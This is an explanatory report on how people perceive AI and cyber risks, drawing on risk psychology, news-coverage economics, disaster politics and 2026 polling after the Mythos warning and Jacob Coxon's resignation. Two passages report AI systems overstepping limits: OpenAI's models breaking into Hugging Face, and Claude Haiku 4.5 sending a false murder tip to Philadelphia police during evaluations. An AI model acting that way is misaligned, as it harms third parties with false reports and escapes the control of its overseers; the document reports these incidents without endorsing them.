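Newness made an activity seem riskier when the researchers controlled for the other eight characteristics. But they also found that an activity seemed riskier when the people exposed to it understood its dangers precisely. For a technology that is both new and poorly understood, these two effects oppose each other. The estimates are shaky because they come from nine overlapping ratings of only 30 items, but they count against the simple rule that people fear a technology more when its dangers are poorly understood.

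Nuclear power is the clearest case of people getting used to a technology without ceasing to fear it. In 1978 it was rated as extremely unfamiliar, but by 2013 it ranked tenth out of 30 items on unfamiliarity. It was still among the most dreaded items and had the second-highest risk score, presumably because people could still picture a meltdown.

AI has no agreed picture of this kind. Its most vivid images come from films about killer robots, which have little to do with a flaw in a video program and may make a warning sound like fiction. Many people also choose to use AI every day to write emails or plan meals, so they may judge a warning about Mythos by the useful, sometimes silly chatbot they know.

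Fearing a danger is also different from believing that it exists. Nobody in the 1978 study doubted that nuclear reactors were real or that handguns could kill, but the dispute over Mythos was largely about whether the model could do what Anthropic said. Someone can dread a collapse of the banking system and still think a company is exaggerating its product's ability to cause one.

Researchers have begun to collect similar ratings for AI. In *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*, Philipp Brauner and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things AI might do in future, in areas from medicine to warfare. People thought many of them were both likely and risky. They judged each one good or bad almost entirely by its perceived risks and benefits, giving more weight to the benefits. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference. If the same holds for hacking,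 persuading people that AI attacks are coming will not by itself change how they feel about AI.

### Learning from quiet years

The year without a catastrophe after the Mythos warning would be weak evidence that the danger was small if defenders had prevented most attacks. People may still find it convincing, because they have read about the danger once or twice but have lived through hundreds of days on which nothing happened.

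*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, a 2004 paper by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, compared learning the odds from a description with learning them from experience. The researchers gave 100 students in Israel choices between gambles, such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is like paying for a precaution, and it is slightly the better deal on average. Half of the students read a description of the odds. The other half could press each of two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see the outcomes before making one choice that counted.

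Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the small certain loss rather than risk a larger one, compared with only 28% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons. The danger was identical, but learning about it from experience made people much more willing to take the risk.

The main reason is simple arithmetic. If something happens with probability *p* on each occasion, the chance of never seeing it in *n* occasions is

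(1 − p)ⁿ

If a certain kind of company has a 1-in-20 chance of a serious break-in each year, its chance of going ten years without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Most such companies will therefore have had no serious break-in over the past decade, and their managers may sincerely report that, in their experience, the danger is exaggerated. In the experiment, people typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total before deciding, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its true odds would predict.

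This finding has held up, although the effect is usually smaller than in the first study. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined results from thousands of participants. On average, choices differed by 9.7 percentage points between people who read the odds and people who learned them by sampling. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and it nearly disappeared when both were risky. Paying for patches is closer to the choice between a safe and a risky option, since the cost is certain and the attack is not. Small samples explained most of the gap, but some of it remained even when experimenters made sure that people saw the rare event about as often as its probability implied.

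People who read the odds of a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, which is one reason they buy lottery tickets. So a newspaper reader who has just learned about Mythos may worry too much at first, then too little after a year in which their computers keep working.

Profession also affects how people judge rare dangers. Hertwig and colleagues point out that a parent may read about a vaccine's rare side effects, while a doctor has vaccinated hundreds of children and seen none. In computer security the pattern is partly reversed. Specialists who clean up after break-ins see one every week because only victims call them. Their sample is large but biased, while an ordinary manager's is small, so each may find the other's attitude hard to understand.

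Recent experience can colour how people judge a slow danger such as climate change. In *Local Warming*, Ye Li, Eric Johnson and Lisa Zaval (2011) found that people who thought the day was warmer than usual believed more firmly in global warming, worried more about it and gave more to a climate charity. Yet one warm afternoon is almost no evidence about the climate, and one quiet month is little better as evidence about the danger from a stock of unpatched software flaws.

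### Delay

Most people would rather have £100 today than £100 next year, and would rather pay a bill next year than today. Psychologists call this time discounting. A standard formula for it, which James Mazur developed in the 1980s from experiments with pigeons, is

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the size of the gain or loss when it arrives, D is the delay, and V is the weight that gain or loss has in a decision now. The value of k differs from person to person, and someone with a high k gives little weight to the future.

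In a simplified example, a hospital manager with a k of 0.5 per year can spend £60,000 to replace some old equipment and prevent an attack two years later that would cost £100,000. The example assumes that the attack is certain to come if the equipment stays.

| Decision | Weight of the cost now | Weight of the loss now | What the manager prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it today, to prevent an attack in two years | £60,000 | £100,000 / (1 + 0.5 × 2) = £50,000 | Wait |
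| Promise today to replace it in five years, to prevent an attack in seven | £60,000 / (1 + 0.5 × 5) ≈ £17,000 | £100,000 / (1 + 0.5 × 7) ≈ £22,000 | Promise |

The manager sincerely intends to replace the equipment in five years. When the five years are up, the first row applies again and the manager prefers to wait. This reversal happens because the discount curve is hyperbolic, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. If people discounted at a constant yearly rate, both figures would shrink by the same proportion over the extra five years and the preference would never reverse.

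The hyperbolic curve usually describes people's choices better than a constant discount rate does. *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage* compared people with and without insula damage and found that the curve fitted every group better. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) tested more than 13,000 people in 61 countries and found similar departures from a constant rate across them.

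Most of these experiments involve money that people will receive. As *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* explains, the same approach applies to future costs, but people generally discount losses less steeply than gains. Estimates of k based on gains may therefore exaggerate how much people neglect future harm.

The larger problem is that nobody knows what delay to enter for D in the formula, because criminals may find a software flaw tomorrow or never. A manager who wants to put off the expense can always assume that D is large. Waiting can also be reasonable, since the hospital might replace the equipment for other reasons before anyone attacks it, and could spend the £60,000 on nurses instead.

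### Psychological distance

Delay is one of several things that can make a danger feel distant. Construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, holds that people think about distant things in abstract terms and near things in concrete detail. In the theory, something can be distant in time, in space, in likelihood or socially, when it happens to people unlike oneself. An unexploited flaw is distant in all four ways, because any harm from it has no known date, place or victim and may never happen.

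Climate campaigners concluded that they should show people local floods instead of polar bears. Some early evidence supported them. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, a survey of the British public by Alexa Spence and colleagues (2012), found that people who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious harm in poor, faraway countries were also more prepared to act, which fits poorly with the idea that distant threats motivate people less. The survey also can't show whether seeing climate change as closer caused the concern, since people who already care about the climate may notice more of its effects nearby.

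Later research has cast doubt on construal level theory. Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić (2014) ran four large replications of experiments on distance and moral judgement. Social distance had the effect originally reported, but distance in time had no systematic effect, and prompting people to think abstractly had the opposite effect to the one originally reported. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) then reanalysed the published literature, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish successes and reject failures. They found that both the evidence for the theory's effects and the size of those effects had been substantially overestimated.

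The case for applying this idea to climate change has also weakened. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed the polls in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) and found that most people already think climate change is happening now and affecting places near them. Experiments that made it feel closer did not reliably lead people to do more about it.

It is therefore reasonable to call an unexploited flaw distant, but doubtful that distance is why people ignore it. Mentioning a local hospital in a security agency's warning would probably do no harm, but that change alone is unlikely to help much.

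### Growth that starts slowly

People also find it hard to judge a danger that grows exponentially. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponentially rising series of numbers and graphs. Often two thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct figure. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with it improved their answers.

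The error had practical consequences in March 2020. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans thought the virus was adding a similar number of cases each day, when the number was multiplying. Instructions did help in this study, as people warned about the mistake gave higher forecasts and were more willing to support restrictions. Perhaps they helped because these participants only needed to see that their first guess was too low, whereas Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to produce an accurate number.

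AI is improving in a way that invites the same mistake. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimated how long a task AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A year contains 12 / 3.6 = 3.33 doublings, so the growth over a year is

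2^3.33 ≈ 10

The best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If that limit was doubling every 3.6 months, it had risen by 13.5 hours in the previous 3.6 months. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 13.5 hours every 3.6 months will forecast about 72 hours after one year and 117 after two. Continued doubling gives about 270 hours after one year and more than 2,700 after two.

The straight-line forecast looks sensible at first because it stays close to the actual figure for several months. After 3.6 months, it predicts 40.5 hours and the actual figure is 54, a modest error. By the time the gap is obvious, people have much less time to prepare.

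None of this shows that the doubling will continue. Exponential growth in the real world always stops, as when a virus runs out of people to infect, and AI could run short of chips, electricity or money. The ability to complete longer tasks also does not translate directly into more harm. The attacks of autumn 2026 used cheap models and known weaknesses, so the abilities of the best model did not limit the damage. The research on exponential growth is a reason to distrust intuition about where a trend leads, but it gives little support for simply extending the curve for ten years.

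### Values and trust

People disagree about climate change even when they have seen the same weather and read the same reports. The shortcuts described so far do not explain this, because they would lead people with similar experience to similar conclusions.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues argue that people tend to accept claims about danger that fit their group's values and resist claims that threaten those values. They call this theory cultural cognition. For example, someone who admires free enterprise will be slower to believe in a danger whose remedy is to regulate industry than someone who distrusts big business. There is some logic to this, because one person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but holding an opinion their group rejects can lose them friends.

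*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan et al., 2012) found that the people with the best grasp of science and numbers were the most divided over the dangers of climate change. Among about 1,500 American adults, greater knowledge went with more worry in those with egalitarian values and slightly less worry in those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. This is evidence against the idea that people disagree because some of them lack knowledge, since in that case those who understood science best should agree with one another.

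Kahan's explanation was that clever people are better at finding reasons for what their group already believes. He and others had reported that people who were good with numbers were especially likely to misread a table of data on gun control when it went against their politics. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand looked for this pattern in a larger and more representative group of Americans and did not find it (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, 2023). Well-informed people are divided over climate, but skilled self-deception may not be the cause.

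Differences in trust could produce much the same divide without any self-deception. In the earlier example of a company's warning, two readers started with the same belief and ended up far apart because only one trusted the company, and neither made a mistake in reasoning. Similarly, if one political group trusts climate scientists and the other does not, every new report will push the groups further apart, and the members who read the most reports will disagree the most.

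People's politics do not yet predict their views on AI warnings as well as they predict views on climate warnings. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs and the venture capital firm a16z both attack AI companies' warnings, the magazine because it distrusts the companies and the firm because it distrusts regulation. David Sacks accused Anthropic of scare tactics while working for a president who favours light regulation, but he still told people to take Mythos seriously.

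That could change if one party adopts the danger as its cause. A hospital manager of any political persuasion can update unpatched software without deciding whether AI companies tell the truth. But people have to decide how much they trust both the companies and the government before they can say whether they want AI models to be licensed.

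## How news and politics divide attention between crises and gradual risks

Most people learn about distant dangers from the news, so what they worry about depends partly on what editors choose to show. A television bulletin has room for only a few stories. Economists have used this limit to study which disasters go unreported and whether that changes how much help the victims get.

### Which disasters reach the news

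In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a 15-year-old near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates, a month after the massacre at Columbine High School. The American networks covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The US ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster two days later, and its victims received American relief, while the victims of the 1999 storm received none.

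Eisensee and Strömberg use these two storms to introduce *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, a study of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks' evening news covered about one in ten of them, and the US government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about one in five.

Severe disasters attract both reporters and aid, so coverage and relief would go together even if coverage had no influence on politicians. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for things that affect coverage but have nothing to do with the victims' needs, such as the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes the networks spent on their top three stories, which rises when there is a lot of other news.

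A disaster during the Olympics was about five percentage points less likely to make the news and about six points less likely to bring relief. The estimates also show how many extra deaths it takes to make up for a busy news period. Each extra minute on the top stories lowered the chance of relief by 0.78 percentage points, while multiplying the deaths by 2.7 (the constant *e*) raised it by 4.42 points. News pressure differed by 9.77 minutes between the quietest and the busiest periods, so

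deaths needed in the busiest period / deaths needed in the quietest = e^(0.78 × 9.77 / 4.42) ≈ 5.6

Nearly six times as many people had to die in the busiest period for the victims to have the same chance of American help.

The kind of disaster mattered far more. The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. According to the paper's introduction, a drought must kill 40,000 people for every person killed in a volcanic disaster to have the same chance of coverage. The conclusion gives a figure of 38,920 for food shortages. These ratios come from a statistical model and do not compare real events. They are so large because ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points. Closing a 45-point gap therefore takes four and a half tenfold increases, which multiply the deaths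 by more than 30,000.

On average, news coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points, because huge earthquakes bring help even without coverage, and small landslides seldom bring it at all. For borderline disasters, which made the news only when little else was happening, the estimate was around 70 points, with a wide margin of error.

Newer evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond American television. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. According to the University of Warwick, articles about a country rose by 7.4% after an earthquake but showed no systematic rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Foreign coverage increased sharply once about 20 people had died. Personal ties also affected coverage. In an example from the University of Bonn's *Droughts and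 Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), a storm that kills 62 people in Mexico would get about as much German coverage as one that kills 100 in Bangladesh.

An unexploited software flaw produces no pictures or deaths, and even a successful break-in rarely kills anyone. By these measures, Mythos should have received little attention in April, during a war. Ministers and bankers may have noticed it anyway because they did not depend on the evening news. Anthropic had briefed senior US officials directly, and the Treasury then summoned the banks.

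### What voters reward

Politicians have little to show for preventing a disaster, but they can hand out money after one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters respond differently to prevention and relief. They compared federal disaster spending with the vote for the president's party in more than 3,000 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They followed the same counties over time, so permanent differences between counties could not explain the results.

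Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on the vote. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

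This was a poor bargain for taxpayers, because preparedness spending prevented far more damage than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced later damage by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion in the three years before an election, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. When they included later years and allowed for interest and depreciation, they valued a dollar of preparedness at about $15. That figure is an average over past projects, so the next dollar would save less if officials had already chosen the best ones.

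In the study, only direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes. Relief shared by a whole community, such as clearing debris, did no better than preparedness, although everyone could see it. Voters may therefore be less short-sighted than the study's title suggests, and part of the explanation may be that they prefer direct payments to public services. Software security has the same disadvantage as a flood wall, because patching a water plant's software protects the whole town without paying any individual.

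Surveys are more hopeful. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research from 2022 in which voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief, while legislators were still more willing to fund relief. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports that opposition to preparedness spending came mainly from a lack of information about its advantages, not from inexperience with disasters. These findings can be consistent with the election results because concern is different from salience. Someone may sincerely support flood defences when a pollster asks about them and still not think of them when voting.

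### How the Colonial Pipeline shutdown made an attack visible

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, discovered that criminals had locked some of its office computers with ransomware. They had got in with a leaked password to an old remote-access account that had no second identity check. The attack did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers rushed to fill up, more than 10,000 petrol stations ran out, and a federal safety agency warned people not to put petrol in plastic bags. The pipeline restarted after five days.

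Social scientists have several models of how an event like this gains and loses attention. One is the "issue-attention cycle", which the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about the environment. The table lists the cycle's five stages and what happened with ransomware at each.

| Stage | What happens | Ransomware in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before public interest | Specialists are alarmed, but most people are not | Criminals had been locking the computers of hospitals and city governments for years |
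| Alarmed discovery | An event frightens people, and they expect a quick solution | Fuel queues in May 2021, and the first compulsory security rules for pipelines before the end of the month |
| Counting the cost | People learn that a solution is expensive, or that somebody benefits from the problem | Pipeline companies complained that the rules were too rigid, and officials made them more flexible in 2022 |
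| Declining interest | People grow bored or discouraged, and another issue arrives | Fuel supplies recovered, and the US withdrawal from Afghanistan dominated the news that August |
| After public interest | Few people think about the problem, but new laws and offices remain | The pipeline rules stayed, and Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks |

Downs described this pattern but did not test it with data. Some issues never fade, and others never reach the alarm stage. But the last stage explains how a short burst of attention can still be useful. For example, a company that had to improve its security in 2021 did not become less secure when the public lost interest.

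In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the "focusing events" that set off public alarm. He described them as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland found that such events change policy mainly when organised groups are ready to use them. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, for example, environmental groups helped end a long deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law.

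The Colonial attack fits this description closely, but a growing stock of unpatched flaws hardly does. Nor does an earlier attack that was probably more serious for national security. Russian spies hid in software from the company SolarWinds and entered nine federal agencies, where they remained for months before anyone noticed them in December 2020. That attack didn't cause queues for petrol, as the Colonial shutdown did. Yet officials were already drafting an executive order on cybersecurity in response to SolarWinds when the pipeline closed. President Biden signed the order on the day the pipeline restarted, and the Colonial attack made the officials' work front-page news.

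*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson and colleagues, describes how a warning changes on its way to the public. It treats scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends as relay stations. Each passes on some of the information, drops the rest and adds its own interpretation. This may make the warning stronger or weaker, and people's response to it can do further harm.

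At Colonial, that further harm was most of what the public experienced. News of a possible shortage led people to rush to buy gas, which emptied the stations, and pictures of empty stations led more people to do the same. A danger can also get less attention as news of it passes along the same chain. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, but it has no smell, nobody is to blame for it, and it doesn't arrive on a particular day.

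The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how such a process can feed itself in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). It combines three steps:

- People who know little about a danger take other people's worry as evidence that it is real.
- Others keep their doubts to themselves because they do not want to seem callous or foolish.
- All this talk makes the danger easier to recall, so more people judge it to be likely and talk about it in turn.

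Campaigners who understand this can start a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, where they believe public alarm went far beyond the evidence of illness. In a cascade, the number of worried people is weak evidence of the size of the danger, since a thousand people who have all read the same article provide only one piece of evidence. The queues of May 2021 grew in the same way, except that each driver who joined made the shortage worse.

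The Colonial Pipeline attack caused queues for fuel and led to new security rules for pipelines. Security elsewhere improved much less, and organisations have still patched only about a quarter of the flaws that attackers are known to use.

### How leaders ranked AI in January 2026

The Mythos warning came three months after the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The people it surveyed in business, government and universities ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th for severity over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. Cyber insecurity already ranked 6th over two years.

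| Danger | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conflict between states | 1st | 19th |
| Extreme weather | 4th | 1st |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | not given here |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30th | 5th |

The World Economic Forum offers two explanations that fit the figures. Respondents may see harm from AI as distant, or they may count it under other headings, such as disinformation and war. An AI-assisted break-in at a bank could reasonably count as a cyberattack, so the low ranking does not prove that these leaders were ignoring the danger Anthropic described in April.

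The wording of the question also matters. When the survey asked for the single danger most likely to cause a crisis in 2026, only 4% of respondents chose AI, which came 8th, and 3% chose cyber insecurity, which came 9th. Rankings are also relative, so if a trade war pushes one danger up the list, another must move down, even if nobody has become less worried about it.

### The surge of September 2026

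On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the announcement had 142 million views within about 36 hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. By Wednesday afternoon, members of Congress from both parties were calling for action. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the race with China, said guardrails were needed.

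No disaster had happened that week, and the message was not new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted at least four earlier resignations or joint statements of this kind since 2023, several by more senior people.

| Resignation | Main complaint | Public support from senior colleagues | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had come second to "shiny products" | Little | 6.1 million |
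| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Little | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The companies were gambling with people's lives | Strong and immediate | 142 million in 36 hours |

Coxon's resignation gave journalists a named person and a conflict to report, which Anthropic's technical document on Mythos had not. The document was about 245 pages long, and reporters had to explain what its test scores meant. The resignation happened on a particular day and came with an accusation that a company had to answer. CNN could interview Coxon, senators could respond, and on 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could say that he mostly agreed, with each reply giving journalists a new story.

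The view counts suggest that the accusation reached more people than the prediction. The opening post, about the resignation and the companies' conduct, had 142 million views on 10 September. The later post, which said that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone, had 24.1 million views in the copy that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) published that day. The gap is partly because many people see only the first post in a thread, and a view means only that a post appeared on a screen.

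Leike had already supplied a person and a conflict, however, so those were not enough. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software developer paddo (2026) argues that the colleagues' response made the difference. People inside the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time Hubinger and others confirmed the account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a "preference cascade", in which people reveal what they already believed once they see that others share it. This differs from the cascade that Kuran and Sunstein described, because Hubinger was not repeating a rumour. His reply was therefore real evidence that senior staff were afraid, though much weaker evidence that their fears were justified.

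The public may also have been readier to listen. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the events of 2026 had dried out. Those events included the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. The break-in partly fits Birkland's definition, because it was sudden and revealed the possibility of something worse, so the attention in September did not arise entirely without an event. But the largest surge came about six weeks after the break-in, which suggests that the break-in alone was not enough. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, likewise thought that the message had not changed, but that people were now frightened enough to believe it.

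Some of the timing was deliberate. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Lambert suspects that Coxon had also asked safety campaigners to help spread the thread, but thinks nobody involved expected such a response. Because so many causes acted at once, a single case cannot show how much each contributed.

Attention to a person can obscure the argument and invite personal attacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought competition made the companies' safety work inadequate, not that the work was fake, and objected to private companies making such decisions alone. Much of that detail was lost as the story was retold. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction but also criticizes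 opponents for spreading falsehoods about Coxon's career and politics. Critics of a technical report would have to find fault with its tests instead.

A much smaller story followed in October, when Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal.

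Unlike Hubinger's estimate, the false tip involved a known model, a named city and a police force that could confirm what it had received. People could understand why a made-up murder tip was bad without a theory of superintelligence. The police also had a familiar complaint, calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The incident showed that a model had already acted outside its intended limits, but it provided almost no evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

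### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics think that stories like Coxon's draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing, such as fraud, discrimination and false information. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to the argument, talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. Critics conclude that these effects would distract from real harm today.

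Separate evidence is needed to show that warnings of extinction attract investment in AI and that this investment distracts people from present problems. Marcus believes a decade of these warnings has mainly made the AI companies richer, because investors put in more money each time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but see no evidence that fear of extinction caused it. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation that would account for both the money and the fear. They add that more investment would not necessarily distract anyone, since some of it could pay for work on present problems.

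Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested critics' claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. If the critics were right, people who read about catastrophe should have cared less about bias and disinformation.

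The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's fears of one, but they remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out, but it does not show how months of such headlines would affect them. The experiments also measured concern, and people can be concerned about many things at once without doing anything about them.

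Institutions have firmer limits. A Senate committee has only so many days for hearings, a regulator has only so many staff, and an evening bulletin lasts half an hour. Eisensee and Strömberg found that an unrelated story can use up that space and deprive disaster victims of relief. Some responses in September support the worry that one AI risk can crowd out others in the same way. Representative Ted Lieu renewed a proposal for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Before then, according to VandeHei and Allen, the backlash had centred on jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

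Coverage of one story can also lead to coverage of related ones. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about seven percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, although they had expected that the networks might tire of disasters. Fear of extinction might draw reporters to other problems with AI in the same way. Researchers could check by counting the hearings, staff and news stories devoted to AI-related fraud or discrimination before and after September 2026, and comparing any changes with those for subjects unrelated to AI.

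How much the two agendas compete also depends on the laws politicians write. A ban on superintelligence would do little for someone who has lost money to a deepfake, but a requirement to report AI models' unintended actions within days would have covered both the false tip in Philadelphia and the break-in at Hugging Face.

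## What polls and votes show about public concern

Most recent polling on public concern about AI comes from the United States. In September 2026, large majorities there told pollsters that AI worried them, that it was developing too fast and that they did not trust the people in charge of it, even though politicians and newspapers give AI much less attention than wars and prices. It is much less clear that people were thinking about AI before pollsters asked about it.

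### What Americans said in September 2026

Several organisations polled Americans in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The highest figure for fear of extinction came from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), which the Connecticut university published on 30 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) describes a poll that Reuters ran with the firm Ipsos. A blog post, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), gives the details of a fourth poll, which Public First carried out for the news site Politico.

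| Poll | What it asked about | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% said they have not |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | The speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
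| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. Someone who puts the chance at only 2% could still be somewhat concerned, so the 73% may include people who don't expect it to happen. In the Politico poll, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain and another 20% saw a significant risk, for a total of 37%. The two questions differ, but both results suggest that a little under 40% of Americans hold the fear strongly.

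When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans also worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Few respondents wanted to abandon the technology. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% preferred to carry on.

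Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% did not have much, while only 3% had a lot. Yet about half of respondents in the Politico poll thought the AI leaders giving the warnings believed them. Someone can think an executive is sincerely afraid and still not want that executive to control the technology.

Many Americans who distrust AI companies are also concerned about AI. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were concerned and 74% had little or no trust in the companies, so at least 47% (73 + 74 − 100) must have been both. Distrust has not led these people to dismiss warnings about AI, and some may be concerned partly because they distrust the companies.

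### What pollsters asked about hacking

These polls reveal little about public concern over the danger Anthropic described in April. The published accounts of the AP-NORC and Reuters/Ipsos polls mention no question about cyberattacks. Quinnipiac's 52% includes people worried about criminals using AI to break into computers, but also people worried about deepfakes, weapons or government surveillance.

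Two other pollsters did mention hacking. On 25 September, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked people in Britain about AI companies' ability to "control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". The question combines two abilities, so a person who thinks a company can control its model but can't stop criminals from misusing it has no good answer. It also measures confidence in companies, not whether people expect an attack.

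In June the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, polled people about government testing of the most advanced AI models. The question listed cyberattacks alongside bioweapons and nuclear attacks (AIPI, 2026). Someone worried only about bioweapons would have reason to support testing, so the poll cannot measure concern about cyberattacks alone.

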